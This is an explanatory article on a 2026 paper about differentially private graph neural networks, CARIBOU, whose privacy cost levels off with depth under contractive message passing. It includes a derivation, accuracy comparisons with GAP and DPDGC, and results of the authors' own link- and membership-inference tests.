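A graph network that learns from a social network may reveal who knows whom. *Differential privacy* limits such leaks by requiring that adding or removing one connection changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. A stricter version protects a whole person, including all of that person's connections.

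Graph networks can protect privacy by adding random noise in every layer. The usual analysis adds up the privacy loss from each layer, so the total for ten layers is ten times that for one. *Convergent Privacy Framework for Multi-layer GNNs through Contractive Message Passing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss levels off if the layers are contractions and the network reveals only its final output.

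A linear example shows why. Suppose each layer shrinks differences by a factor ρ, one connection shifts a layer's output by at most Δ, and each layer adds noise with standard deviation σ. After K layers, the accumulated shift is at most Δ(1 + ρ + ⋯ + ρ^(K−1)), because earlier shifts have shrunk. Earlier noise has shrunk too, so the total variance is σ²(1 + ρ² + ⋯ + ρ^(2(K−1))). The privacy cost is proportional to the squared shift divided by this variance, which is

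(Δ²/σ²) × (1 − ρ^K)/(1 + ρ^K) × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

Zheng and colleagues obtain the same expression for nonlinear contractions by adapting a result about noisy gradient descent. The usual analysis has K in place of the last two factors. At ρ = 0.8, the product of these two factors is 7.3 for ten layers and 9 for a hundred.

The reduction in noise is therefore large only for deep networks. At ten layers, it is only 15% for the same privacy. Zheng and colleagues' system, CARIBOU, also changes each layer to mix in the average of all nodes and restore the original features. The table compares its accuracy with that of two earlier private methods. In the chain datasets, only the first node of each chain has an informative feature, so the network has to carry information along the chain.

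| Dataset and what is protected | ε | CARIBOU | GAP | DPDGC | CARIBOU without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, connections | 1 | 85.1% | 77.1% | 75.5% | 89.3% |
| Cora, whole nodes | 1 | 80.8% | 34.0% | 33.6% | 89.3% |
| Facebook, connections | 1 | 74.0% | 68.5% | 60.6% | 79.0% |
| Facebook, connections | 16 | 74.5% | 76.0% | 81.2% | 79.0% |
| Chain-S, connections | 1 | 84.4% | 65.6% | 43.8% | 100% |
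| Chain-X, connections | 1 | 66.0% | 67.0% | 39.0% | 100% |

CARIBOU's advantage is largest when privacy is strict and can disappear when privacy is looser. These figures are the best results over several runs and settings, so they are optimistic and may favour methods with more settings to adjust.

Zheng and colleagues also attacked their own system. They used one attack to infer whether two nodes were connected, where a score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect success. With protection, its scores fell from a range of 0.86 to 0.998 to below 0.5. A second attack, used to infer whether a node was in the training data, was mostly unaffected. On one dataset it scored about 0.70 both with and without protection. This is consistent with the guarantee, since even ε = 1 allows a score of about 0.73 when δ is negligible.

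The privacy cost levels off with depth only if intermediate states stay secret. GAP feeds the output of every layer to its classifier, so its privacy cost still grows with depth. The new bound would also not hold against an attacker who can read CARIBOU's internal states. It is also an open question whether the cost levels off in graph networks with attention, because their layers need not be contractions.

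Contraction also weakens useful signals. At ρ = 0.8, a signal that passes through ten layers shrinks to 11% of its original size, while every layer adds noise. This helps explain why privacy reduced accuracy by only 4 points on Cora, where each node has informative features of its own, but by 16 to 34 points on the two sets of chains.
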